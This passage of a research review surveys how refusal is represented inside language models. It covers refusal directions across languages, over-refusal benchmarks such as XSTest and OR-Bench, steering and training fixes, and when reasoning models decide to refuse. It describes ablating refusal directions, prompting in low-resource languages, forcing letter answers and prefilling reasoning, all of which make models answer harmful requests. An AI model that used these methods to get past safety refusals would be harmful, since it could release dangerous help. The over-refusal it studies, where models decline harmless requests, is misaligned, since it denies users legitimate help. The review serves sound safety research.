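The evidence for this order of events is weaker than the evidence that the two parts exist. Activations generally grow longer in later layers, and Son and colleagues didn't rescale $d_K$ and $d_S$ before measuring them, so some of the late divergence may reflect that growth. The residuals already had lengths of 0.32 to 0.39 in the first half of the network, so the model distinguishes the two kinds of question well before the end. The late change may be in how it prepares to word the refusal.

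### The same refusal in different languages

Translating prompts allows the reverse comparison, because it changes the words but keeps the reason for refusing. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. Ablating a direction computed from the English prompts greatly reduced refusals in the other languages, and ablating directions from German, Chinese and Thai had similar effects. Adding the directions made models refuse more. The directions were nearly parallel across languages, though some of that similarity could come from using translations of the same prompts.

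Yoruba was the exception. Llama 3.1 8B answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba before any intervention, compared with 2% in English. Wang and colleagues attribute failures outside English to poorer separation between harmful and harmless prompts, which they measured with the silhouette score (close to 1 when clusters are compact and far apart). The score was 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. But Llama answered only 3.5% of harmful requests in German, so the score doesn't explain why Yoruba is so much worse.

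In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) offer a better explanation. They tested three models in 23 languages, grouped by how much text each language has online. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. A direction computed from ten high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, with an AUC above 0.85 in most cases, but prompts in those languages had lower projections onto it.

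Suppose a model refuses when the projection exceeds 3. In English, harmful prompts project to 4 and harmless ones to −1. In a low-resource language, the values are 2 and −3. The gap is 5 in both languages, but the model refuses the harmful prompts only in English. Consistent with this account, adding the direction restored many refusals in low-resource languages, and reaching the peak refusal rate in those languages took larger amounts. Some requests still got an answer, so the shift isn't the whole explanation.

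A refusal direction is harder to extract from a language in which the model rarely refuses. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to the comparison, using Qwen2.5 14B. The model answered 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. The Belarusian direction worked well in most of the languages tested, while the Bashkir and Tajik directions didn't suppress refusal even in their own languages. With so few refusals, the Bashkir and Tajik averages probably contained little of the refusal signal.

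Ivanova concludes that directions from such languages don't reliably control refusal anywhere. That is a little too strong, since ablating the Tajik direction raised the share of harmful requests answered in Belarusian from 25% to 72%. Adding the English direction also increased refusal in languages where the model rarely refuses, cutting the share of harmful requests answered to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse in these languages, but harmful requests seldom trigger refusal.

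The shared part may be only one-dimensional. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) fitted five orthogonal directions to activations in 18 languages, and only the first separated harmful from harmless prompts well across languages. This may partly follow from requiring the directions to be orthogonal, because if the first captures the whole difference in means, the others capture none of it. Ifebi and colleagues also found that harm became hard to detect in late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. Aziz and colleagues could still detect it in Yoruba at earlier layers, so the signal may fade as it passes through the network.

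### One mechanism or several?

These results might mean that a model has one refusal mechanism that produces refusals in several styles, or that it has several mechanisms that produce similar wording. The first reading fits the finding that different directions all induce refusal but change the reason given. The second fits the low cosine similarities and the refusals that remain after a safety direction is ablated, including refusals the model was instructed to give.

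A mixture of the two fits best. Suppose one coordinate detects harm, a second detects missing knowledge, and both feed a third that makes the model refuse. Relative to their controls, safety refusals are at $(3, 0, 5)$ and knowledge refusals at $(0, 3, 5)$. The cosine between these directions is $25/34 \approx 0.74$, within the range that Son and colleagues found. Adding either direction raises the third coordinate, so either can induce refusal. Ablating the safety direction lowers the third coordinate of a knowledge refusal from 5 to about 1.3, which could stop some knowledge refusals and leave others intact.

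In this example, the reasons have separate detectors but share a later step. The cross-language results suggest a similar arrangement, since a request in Tajik may fail to trigger refusal even though the English direction can still induce it. The shared step could be a decision to refuse or just preparation for words such as "sorry", and existing experiments don't show which. Son and colleagues examined the replies when they added their directions, but measured only projections when they ablated parts of the network. A more direct test would be to ablate the common part and the residuals separately, then check whether the model answers and what reasons it gives.

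## What happens inside a model when it refuses a harmless request?

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Where can I buy a can of coke?", which Llama 2 70B called harmful and illegal, apparently because "coke" can also mean cocaine. Inside a model, the general refusal direction contributes to both correct and mistaken refusals, but over-refusals also have a component of their own, which varies with the task in at least one model.

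### Measuring over-refusal

XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones. Some use a figure of speech such as "kill time", and others ask about violence in a video game or the private details of a fictional character. Another 200 prompts are unsafe counterparts. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

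In 2023, Llama 2 70B fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without its original system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), those rates fell to 14% and 15.6%. Röttger and colleagues concluded that models were overly sensitive to particular words.

Newer models soon answered almost all of XSTest's safe prompts, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automatically generated harder ones for *OR-Bench*. An open model with few safeguards wrote harmful requests and rewrote them as harmless ones, and three other models voted on which rewrites were safe. The benchmark has 80,000 of these prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000, plus 600 harmful prompts to check whether models still refuse those. Llama 2 70B refused 96% of the hard subset and Llama 3.1 70B only 3%. These figures don't estimate how often the models refuse harmless requests in everyday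 use, because Cui and colleagues filled the hard subset with prompts that leading models refuse. Some of the hard prompts are also borderline, such as a question about legitimate ways to keep assets from being discovered.

Models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89 across 32 models). This pattern would appear if models differed mainly in a single threshold for refusing, but a correlation across models can't show how any one model works.

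Current benchmarks still score both kinds of error. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public evaluations with a test of whether refusals hold up under adversarial prompts. In commercial systems, though, something other than the model may block a harmless request, and no direction in the model's activations would explain that block. For example, Anthropic says in its report on Claude Fable 5.1 that its safety classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses.

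### A direction for each task

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* studies refusals of harmless tasks that involve alarming text. For example, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to classify the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" Classifying the sentiment of any sentence is harmless, so a refusal counts as over-refusal. The other tasks were translation, decryption, rephrasing and answering questions from a supplied text. The researchers used rephrasing only for examples of refused harmful requests, because rewriting a harmful text can itself do harm.

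At each layer $l$, the study computes a general refusal direction $r$ and an over-refusal direction $v$ from three average activations:

$$r^{(l)} = \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmful, refused}} - \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmless, answered}}, \qquad v^{(l)} = \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmless, refused}} - \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmless, answered}}$$

Computing $v$ within one task gives a task-specific direction. The enclosed text still differs between the two sides of the subtraction, so $v$ may partly represent alarming words.

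The cosine similarity between the average over-refusal direction and the general direction levelled off well below 1 as depth increased, and was 0.41 at layer 17. The task-specific directions aligned only slightly with the general direction in the middle layers. However, in the same paper's comparison of several models, the cosine was 0.67 for Llama and 0.90 for Gemma 3 4B. Both directions are calculated by subtracting the same average, which tends to raise the cosine.

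Activations grouped mainly by task. At layer 12, the silhouette score for the task clusters was 0.45, while the score for separating refused from answered prompts within a task never exceeded 0.17. Wrongly refused prompts stayed inside the cluster for their task, away from the harmful prompts. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can refuse a request while representing it as harmless.

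Throughout the middle layers, it took more components to explain 80% of the variance among wrongly refused prompts than among refused harmful ones. The paper cites this as evidence that wrongly refused prompts occupy a higher-dimensional subspace. But the analysis pools prompts from different tasks, so some of the extra components may only distinguish tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis.

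A more direct measure is how much of a set of task-specific directions one direction can capture:

| Model | Harmful refusals | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

The difference is large only in Llama, and the paper acknowledges that its account of over-refusal is weaker for the other two models.

Even in Llama, sampling noise could explain part of the gap. Over-refusal directions are short, because refused and answered prompts within a task lie close together, and short directions are harder to estimate. Suppose two tasks share exactly the same true direction, of length $d$, and each estimate adds independent noise of length $e$ at right angles to it. The cosine between the estimates is

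$$\frac{d^2}{d^2 + e^2}$$

With $e = 3$, the cosine is 0.9 for a true length of 9 but only 0.5 for a true length of 3. In the original five-task data, all 48 over-refusals came from translation and sentiment analysis, and each average uses fewer than 30 prompts. The paper describes the directions as consistent within a task, which counts against this explanation. Comparing directions from two halves of the same task's prompts would measure that consistency.

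### Correcting over-refusal with one vector

If $v$ has a cosine of 0.41 with $r$, ablating $r$ leaves $\sqrt{1 - 0.41^2} \approx 91\%$ of $v$'s length in place. Ablation still cut over-refusals from 55% to 25%, so the part of $v$ that lies along $r$ matters more than its length suggests. This is consistent with Joad and colleagues' finding that many kinds of refusal share latents. Correct refusals also depend on this shared part, and they fell from 65% to 20%.

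Task-dependent steering did better. It eliminated over-refusals in the test, but the model refused only 30% of harmful requests, less than half the rate without steering. The researchers recommend such steering only for tasks that a developer has already marked as benign.

An earlier method removes the overlap before ablating anything. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, computed a false-refusal vector $w$, the difference in means between harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse and ordinary harmless ones. They then subtracted the part of $w$ that lies along the general refusal direction:

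$$w' = w - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top w$$

For example, with $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and $w = (3, 2, 4)$, the result is $w' = (0, 2, 0)$. Ablating $w'$ sets the second coordinate of an activation to zero and leaves its projection on $\hat{r}$ unchanged.

The subtraction made a large difference in Llama 2 7B:

| Vector ablated | Harmful requests answered | Hard OR-Bench prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
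| None | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| $w$ | 46.1% | 100% |
| $w'$ | 3.1% | 65.6% |

The correction was weaker in Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B, which still refused more than half of the hard prompts afterwards. One vector can therefore correct some over-refusal with little loss of safety, provided it isn't the general refusal direction. How much over-refusal remains probably depends on how far different kinds of over-refusal share a direction, which seems to vary by model.

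### Two meanings of "refusal subspace"

Two methods from 2026 correct over-refusal with what their authors call a refusal subspace, but the subspaces are different kinds of object.

To isolate the effect of emotional wording, *EmoRSS* puts a statement about the user's feelings in front of an otherwise unchanged request. In one example, the calm version begins "My thoughts are calm" and the distressed version begins "My thoughts are racing". The distressed wording raised the share of harmless requests that got no substantive answer from 5.7% to 22.9% in Qwen3 8B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%, a difference of a handful of requests.

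Distress also moved the activations of harmless requests towards refusal, by 0.21 standard deviations in Qwen and 0.16 in Llama. These shifts are similar in size even though the two models' behaviour changed by different amounts, so movement along this one direction doesn't explain how much refusal increased.

The method defines its refusal subspace by the 32 SAE latents closest to a refusal direction and averages how distress changes them. It converts the average change into a single fixed vector in activation space and subtracts a multiple of that vector at the last token of the prompt.

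Subtracting that vector at its measured size lowered refusals of harmless requests by only 0.5 points in Llama and 4.2 in Qwen. The main results use 20 times that size in Llama and 10 times in Qwen. At these strengths, the method does more than reverse the effect of distress, and is better understood as pushing the model away from refusal along a well-chosen vector. The choice of vector seems to matter, because a plain refusal direction at matched strength left 17.2% of harmless requests unanswered in Llama, compared with 7.3% for EmoRSS.

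In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) change the model's training instead. Their method, GOAL, uses gradients, which describe how a small change in each trainable weight would change the model's error on a training example. They computed gradients for harmful prompts with refusals as the target replies, then used SVD to find the ten strongest directions among them, which span GOAL's refusal subspace.

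During fine-tuning, GOAL filters the gradient $g$ of any harmless prompt that models tend to refuse, for which the target is a helpful reply:

$$\tilde{g} = g - VV^\top g$$

The columns of $V$ are the ten directions. The method leaves gradients from harmful prompts and ordinary harmless prompts unchanged. A second part of the method trains the model to keep its final-layer activations for harmful prompts separate from those for wrongly refused prompts.

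The reasoning behind the filter is that learning to refuse harmful prompts can spill over. Let $\bar{g}$ be the average gradient on harmful prompts, and let $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ be the gradients of a harmless prompt with a refusal and a helpful reply as its target. For this harmless prompt, a small training step of size $\eta$ along $-\bar{g}$ changes the log-probability of the refusal, relative to the helpful reply, by about

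$$\eta\,(g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}})^\top \bar{g}$$

Chen and colleagues found that $\bar{g}$ was more similar to $g_{\text{refuse}}$ than to $g_{\text{help}}$, which suggests that the harmless prompt drifts towards refusal.

Some of that similarity is almost automatic. For a single token and a single weight matrix, the gradient is $\delta a^\top$, where $a$ is the incoming activation and $\delta$ is the error signal at the output. The inner product of two such gradients is $(\delta_1^\top \delta_2)(a_1^\top a_2)$. Examples whose target replies begin with the same words tend to have similar error signals, whatever the prompts are about. The drift may still be real, but GOAL's subspace could reflect the stock wording of refusals as much as anything about harm.

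| | EmoRSS | GOAL |
|---|---|---|
| Each vector has one number per | dimension of the residual stream | trainable weight |
| Source of the subspace | SAE directions near a refusal direction | Gradients on harmful prompts |
| Dimensions | 32 | 10 |
| Use | Supplies a vector to subtract while the model runs | Filters updates during training |

One can't add a vector from GOAL's subspace to an activation or measure its angle to a refusal direction.

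Both methods made models answer more harmless requests at little or no cost in safety:

| Method and model | Harmless requests answered, before and after | Harmful requests handled safely, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| EmoRSS, Llama 3.1 8B | 78.7%, 92.7% | 100%, 100% |
| EmoRSS, Qwen3 8B | 77.1%, 92.7% | 99.5%, 97.9% |
| GOAL, Gemma 7B | 62.3%, 70.1% | 90%, 97% |
| GOAL, Llama 2 7B | 26.5%, 77.0% | 96%, 96% |
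| GOAL, Llama 2 13B | 20.0%, 73.0% | 96%, 97% |

The EmoRSS and GOAL rows aren't comparable because the EmoRSS rows use distressed versions of prompts from several benchmarks, while the GOAL rows use the hard OR-Bench prompts and JailbreakBench. EmoRSS lowered Qwen's MMLU score from 65.0% to 61.5% but raised Llama's slightly.

Most of GOAL's gain in the Llama models came from the training examples. Ordinary fine-tuning without the subspace raised Llama 2 7B to 66.0% and Llama 2 13B to 59.0% on the hard prompts. Adding only the gradient filter raised them to 72.0% and 70.0%. All three models tested with GOAL are old, and the two Llama models initially refused far more harmless requests than newer models do.

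### Who seems to be asking

A model may infer more about a user than distress. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* (2026) divides a model's picture of the user into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, and finds that each occupies a low-dimensional subspace. Projections onto directions within these subspaces predicted whether a model would refuse a given prompt. Moving activations along these directions changed the profile the model inferred, but the evidence linking them to refusal is only predictive. If the link is causal, a chatbot that remembers its users could refuse one person's request and answer the same request from another.

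Behavioural tests suggest that personas in the prompt affect false refusals, though less than the choice of model does. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) fitted a logistic regression to false refusals, with persona as one of the predictors. The coefficient for a Black persona was 2.62, which multiplies the odds of refusal by about 14 relative to the reference persona. But the coefficient for a white persona was 2.18, a factor of about 9, so mentioning any race may account for much of the effect.

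### Is a reply without a refusal a better reply?

Most work on over-refusal counts any answer as a success. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) checked the quality of answers to users who disclose suicidal thoughts, where a refusal can leave a person in distress without support. They tested eight models on social media posts and scored each reply for refusal and for 29 possible faults, including inattention, inaccurate information and uncritical agreement.

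A refusal direction computed from generic harmful and harmless instructions predicted which posts from people in distress the models would refuse to engage with, even though none of the instructions were about suicide or self-harm. In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC ranged from 0.88 to 0.93 across datasets. Ablating the direction greatly reduced these refusals, so the models seem to refuse such posts partly through the same mechanism that rejects harmful requests.

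However, the replies generally got worse. The table shows results for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, on Reddit posts, about half of which it had originally refused. The guidance is a protocol, written with clinicians' help, that tells the model how to acknowledge distress, check on safety and point to support. In this test, the prompt also included labels describing the post.

| Condition | Refused or did not engage | Named the risk of suicide or self-harm | Had at least one fault |
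|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 35.3% | 49.8% | 44.7% |
| Refusal direction ablated | 18.6% | 38.4% | 71.4% |
| Random direction ablated | 31.4% | 51.9% | 47.8% |
| Guidance | 1.7% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Guidance, with its shift along the refusal direction undone | 10.5% | 99.8% | 3.7% |

Ablation increased the share of faulty replies in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, and left it unchanged in the sixth. Part of the increase may be because a longer, more engaged reply has more room for mistakes than a brief refusal. But this can't explain all of it, since the guided replies were even more engaged and had far fewer faults.

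Guidance moved Phi-4-mini's activations away from refusal. When Goel and colleagues undid that movement (last row), some refusals came back but the replies stayed nearly free of faults, so most of the improvement in quality came from something other than the refusal direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, undoing the movement didn't bring back the refusals. A language model judged all of these replies, so the scores don't show whether a person in crisis would find them helpful.

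Some developers have moved away from a choice between answering and refusing. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (2025) describes training GPT-5 to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, which makes a refusal count less informative. Low over-refusal doesn't guarantee good replies in frontier models either. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but also some regressions in how they responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, and better instructions also helped in Goel and colleagues' experiment.

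## Where in the network, and when, is refusal decided?

Many parts of a chat model contribute to the refusal direction within one pass through the network, and no one has found a single place where the model decides to refuse. Reasoning models also write out a chain of thought before they reply, and that text can change whether they refuse.

### How components build a direction

A component here is the attention part or the MLP of one layer. Since the residual stream is a running sum, a difference in means splits into one piece for the embedding and one for each earlier component:

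$$r = r_{\text{emb}} + \sum_c r_c, \qquad \alpha_c = \frac{r_c^\top r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

Here $r_c$ is the average output of component $c$ on harmful requests minus its average output on harmless ones, and $\alpha_c$ is the share of $r$ that component $c$ supplies. At a template token, $r_{\text{emb}}$ is zero because the token is the same in every request. The shares then add up to 1, though some can be negative.

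Suppose three components contribute $(3, 1, 3)$, $(1, -1, 2)$ and $(-1, 0, -1)$ to the direction $r = (3, 0, 4)$. Their shares of $r$ are 0.84, 0.44 and −0.28, so the third component writes against refusal.

### Which components are enough to suppress refusal

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026), a later study by COSMIC's first author, tested which components matter in four open models. For each model, the researchers chose the layer at which ablating the refusal direction from the residual stream suppressed refusal most. They then ablated the direction only from the outputs of individual earlier components.

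Even the smallest model had 27 candidate components, which gives about 134 million possible subsets. The researchers therefore started with all the components and dropped them one at a time. They first dropped those that had little effect on the projections of harmful requests, then those that had little effect on the replies. They used 463 validation prompts to choose the components and 512 others to measure the results.

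| Model | Attention parts kept | MLPs kept | Share of all components | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 48.1% | 88.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 2 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 37.9% | 96.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 28.6% | 100.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 of 19 | 7 of 19 | 28.2% | 90.9% |

Ablating the direction from only the excluded components had almost no effect in Gemma and Phi. It had some effect in Mistral and more in Qwen, so those two models probably carry the signal more redundantly.

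The researchers call these sets sparse, which fits the attention components better than the MLPs. The sets are also not unique. Different stopping rules gave sets containing 20–56% of the components, although a core of 8 to 12 components remained when the researchers broke ties at random. Siu and colleagues therefore claim that their sets are sufficient, not that they are the smallest possible. The test covers only suppressing refusal, so other components might matter for inducing it.

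The selected components supply only 50–63% of the refusal direction, but ablating them can still be enough because a component's share of the difference in means doesn't measure everything it writes. For example, an MLP that added 2 units along the refusal direction for every request, harmful or not, would contribute nothing to the difference in means, but ablating its output would lower a harmful request's projection by 2. The MLPs in this study tended to write towards refusal on both kinds of request, while the attention components distinguished the two more sharply and made the largest individual contributions. This difference makes sense at a template token, since only attention can bring in information about the request.

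### Does refusal use only half the coordinates?

Siu and colleagues also report sparsity over the coordinates of the residual stream. They kept the largest coordinates of the refusal direction until they accounted for 95% of its squared length, which took 51–54% of the coordinates. Ablation at the selected components using only those coordinates kept 86–99% of the full effect. They conclude that refusal lines up with particular coordinate axes.

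The numbers don't support that conclusion. In a random vector with normally distributed coordinates, the largest 55% or so of the coordinates account for 95% of the squared length, so the refusal direction is hardly sparser than a random vector. The shortened vector also has a cosine of about 0.97 with the original, so it should work almost as well.

As a control, the researchers rotated the refusal direction at random and applied the same procedure, and the effect nearly vanished. But they didn't rotate the activations, so they were just testing a random direction, which would probably do little even with all its coordinates. A better control would rotate both and check whether refusal still needed about half of the coordinates.

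### From components to attention heads

The attention part of a layer contains many heads, each able to read from different tokens. Refusal looks spread out across these heads. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* replaced the output of one head at a time in Llama 3.1 8B with that head's output from a prompt the model answered. Replacing the output of any one of the most influential heads reversed only 3 of 49 over-refusals, and doing so for any one of the 15 heads tested reversed none of 10 refusals of harmful requests.

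In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson attributed 45% of the heads' measured effect to the top ten heads and 80% to the top 67. MLPs supplied 38% of what the model wrote at the decision site. These findings are compatible with the smaller sets above because each attention component in those sets includes all the heads in its layer.

The location also varies by model. Son and colleagues looked for attention heads that write along the direction shared by safety and knowledge refusals. The strongest heads were in the last fifth of the network in their Llama and Qwen models, but were spread over early and middle layers in Gemma. Ablating the top five reduced the projection onto that direction more than ablating random heads did, but the researchers say this does not establish a complete circuit.

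Some components push against refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* examined Sarvam-30B, a multilingual reasoning model that sends each token through a few of many specialised MLPs, called experts. In the last layer, the experts made refusal words more likely and attention made them less likely. Weakening attention in that layer made the model refuse 54% of the malicious requests it had been answering, and only one of 35 harmless requests. A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had the same kind of opposition between late experts and attention.

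### Before or during the chain of thought?

A chat model without a chain of thought usually has to decide whether to refuse by the first few words of its reply. A reasoning model could decide while processing the prompt, during the chain of thought, or at the start of the answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied this in four open models. Three learned to reason by imitating a larger model (distillation). The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, was trained with reinforcement learning that included reasoning about safety rules.

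The researchers generated five chains of thought for each of 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts, then five answers from each chain. A language model scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the chain has no influence, answers from one chain should vary as much as answers from different chains. The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores.

| Model | Same prompt | Same prompt and chain |
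|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of this drop would occur even if the chain had no influence. Suppose 1 of the 25 answers to a prompt complies and the rest refuse. The standard deviation over all 25 is 0.20. It is 0.4 within the chain that has the compliant answer and 0 within the other four, which averages 0.08. Shuffling the answers among the chains would show how much of the drop comes from this effect.

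Better evidence comes from prompts where the outcome varied between chains but was nearly constant within each one. If the chain had no influence, five chains for an evenly split prompt would each have a uniform outcome about once in a million times. Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled 32 such prompts for each of two models, so the chain clearly determines the outcome on some prompts.

They then cut each chain off after one sentence, after two, and so on, and let the model finish it ten times from each point. In the distilled Llama model, the outcome was often fixed after the opening sentence. Of two openings with nearly the same meaning, one could lead to consistent refusal and the other to consistent compliance. The distilled Qwen model largely showed the same pattern. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually.

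These results apply to prompts selected because the chain of thought mattered, so they don't show how often it does. The two models also differ in size and training, so distillation may not be the reason the opening sentence matters so much. But the experiment does show that, for these prompts, the model's state before it starts reasoning determines only the probability that it will refuse. The activations at the end of a prompt are the same in every run, so they can't explain why some runs end in refusal and others don't.

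Other choices can be largely settled earlier. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found that, before a reasoning model had written any visible reasoning, probes on its activations could predict whether it would call an external tool. Steering those early activations often changed the decision.

### Two contrasts, at the prompt and in the chain

Yamaguchi and colleagues also extracted two refusal directions from each reasoning model. They found the first by comparing activations at the end of prompts the model consistently refused with those at the end of prompts it consistently answered. For the second, they averaged activations over whole chains of thought and compared chains that always led to refusal with chains that always led to compliance. The two directions generally had low cosine similarity.

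Ablating either direction reduced refusal on 24 test prompts that all four models normally refused. In the distilled Llama model, ablating the chain direction raised the average compliance score to 0.89, compared with 0.29 for the prompt direction. In the other three models, ablating the prompt direction had a slightly larger effect.

This comparison can't show where refusal is decided, because the researchers ablated both directions at every layer and every token. Ablating the prompt direction therefore also changed the chain of thought. To compare the two stages, they would have to ablate each direction only while the model processes the prompt, and then only while it reasons.

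Ablation also did more damage than in the earlier chat models. Ablating the chain direction typically lowered scores on mathematics, science and reasoning tests by 5–30% of their original value. Either the directions overlap with something the model uses to reason, or an intervention that is harmless over a short reply causes errors that accumulate over a long chain.

### Separating the activations from the text

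Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the two influences in the same distilled Llama model. On 100 harmful requests that the model always refused, they subtracted a refusal direction from its activations while controlling which chain of thought was in its context.

| Activations | Chain of thought | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Steered | Original | 39% |
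| Steered | None | 70% |
| Steered | Written under steering | 94% |
| Not steered | Written under steering | 48% |

The first and last rows show that either influence can change the outcome by itself. Together they reversed nearly every refusal. The original chain also seems to have made the refusal harder to reverse, since steering worked better without it. But Yang and colleagues don't report how often the model refuses with no chain and no steering, so removing the chain may account for some of the 70%. The study covers one model, and the steering results vary by layer.

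The text can also move a model towards refusal. When Reblitz-Richardson started GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused 7 out of 7 times. Starting it with the opposite argument reversed 6 of 10 refusals. The samples are small, but the results agree with the gradual pattern that Yamaguchi and colleagues found in this model.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it at every token. In reasoning models with weak safeguards, the predicted probability of refusal stayed high through most of the reasoning, then fell sharply at the template tokens that close it. Models with stronger safeguards showed little or no fall.

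The probe had learned to distinguish refused requests in one dataset from ordinary conversations in another. Its high scores during the chain may have been a response to discussion of harm, so they don't prove that the model was going to refuse. An intervention gives better evidence that the closing tokens matter. Yin and colleagues identified attention heads that lowered the refusal score at those tokens, and ablating 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10% in poorly protected models.

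### When the answer has to be a letter

The required form of an answer can also affect refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 3,668 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Without the answer options, Llama refused in about 10% of its replies (ten per question) and Qwen in about 1% (eight per question). When the prompt included the options and asked for a letter, both models almost never refused, and they were about as accurate on questions they had refused without the options as on the others.

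The refusal signal was also weaker in the multiple-choice format. In Llama, activations for questions that the model usually refused had a cosine of only about 0.035 with the refusal direction in that format, compared with 0.11 to 0.12 in the open format and about 0.03 for harmless control prompts. In a test on 154 of these questions, the instruction to give only a letter accounted for most of the change. Adding it cut the probability of a typical refusal opening from about 0.5 to 0.05, while presenting the options without it left much of the refusal in place.

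The study argues that choosing a letter competes with refusing. In Llama, ablating ten heads that promote answer letters lowered the correct letter's probability from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised the refusal opening's from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads had little effect. This is weak evidence of competition, because making letters less likely automatically makes other tokens more likely. A better test would check whether the refusal opening gained more than other non-letter tokens. In Qwen, the ablation didn't bring refusal back, and the cosine comparison used only 40 and 27 refused questions in its two groups.

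For safety testing, the behavioural result matters more than the proposed mechanism. A high multiple-choice score shows that a model has hazardous knowledge, but not that it would share that knowledge in conversation. A low score doesn't show that its safeguards work. The study recommends reporting open-ended results alongside multiple-choice ones.

### When the meaning returns but the refusal doesn't

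*Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) tested whether refusal follows the meaning of a complete message by comparing three versions of a harmful message. The first asserted a claim, the second raised the claim without committing to it, and the third restored the commitment in a separate element. Across 108 matched sets, Qwen3.5-VL-27B refused 30% of the first version, 8% of the second and 19% of the third.

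The researchers then selected 13 sets in which the model refused only the direct assertion. Its replies showed that it treated the restored version as endorsing the claim. When they replaced the model's late-layer activations for the restored version with those for the direct assertion, it refused in 12 of the 13. The copied activations came from a run that ended in refusal, so this mainly shows that they contained what the model needed to refuse.

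More specific tests explain the gap better. Refusal returned in 11 cases when the researchers restored only the part of the difference that lay along the original change from assertion to non-assertion. It returned in one case when they first removed most of that part's overlap with a refusal direction. In 105 other samples, restoring the commitment recovered 63% of the lost refusal signal.

A simple threshold could produce this pattern. Suppose the direct assertion has a refusal signal of 10 and the uncommitted version has 0. Restoring the commitment brings the signal back to 6.3, and a model that refuses only above 8 will still answer. Xu and colleagues found evidence for the partial recovery, but their detailed tests use a few cases chosen because they show the mismatch. The model's activations also distinguish the three versions from the first layer onwards, so a difference in activations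 doesn't by itself explain the refusals.

### Telling a decision from its traces

A measurement at a single token can miss signals that a model carries across several. In a separate test on seven pairs of messages, Xu and colleagues copied activations from the version the model answered into the version it refused. Copying them at the punctuation mark changed no outcomes, while doing so at the final token changed four or five, depending on the layer. Copying the whole span between these two positions changed all seven.

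The choice of layer also matters. In Llama 3.1 8B, Reblitz-Richardson replaced the activations of a harmful request with those of a matched harmless one. At earlier layers this consistently lowered the refusal signal, but by layer 16 it no longer did. Testing only layer 16 would make refusal look almost impossible to reverse, when earlier layers may already have determined whether the model refuses.

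In reasoning models, the first generated token can be an especially misleading sign of whether the model will refuse. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that habitual openings such as "Okay" became the top predictions in the late layers whether or not the final answer was harmful. A score based on refusal words at that position would therefore miss refusals that come after the reasoning.

Reading predictions from intermediate layers has a similar limit. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* found that in ten refusals by Qwen2.5 7B, "sorry" first became the top prediction at blocks 22 to 23 of 28. The study notes that this result doesn't identify where the model decides to refuse. It may only show where the model chooses the word.

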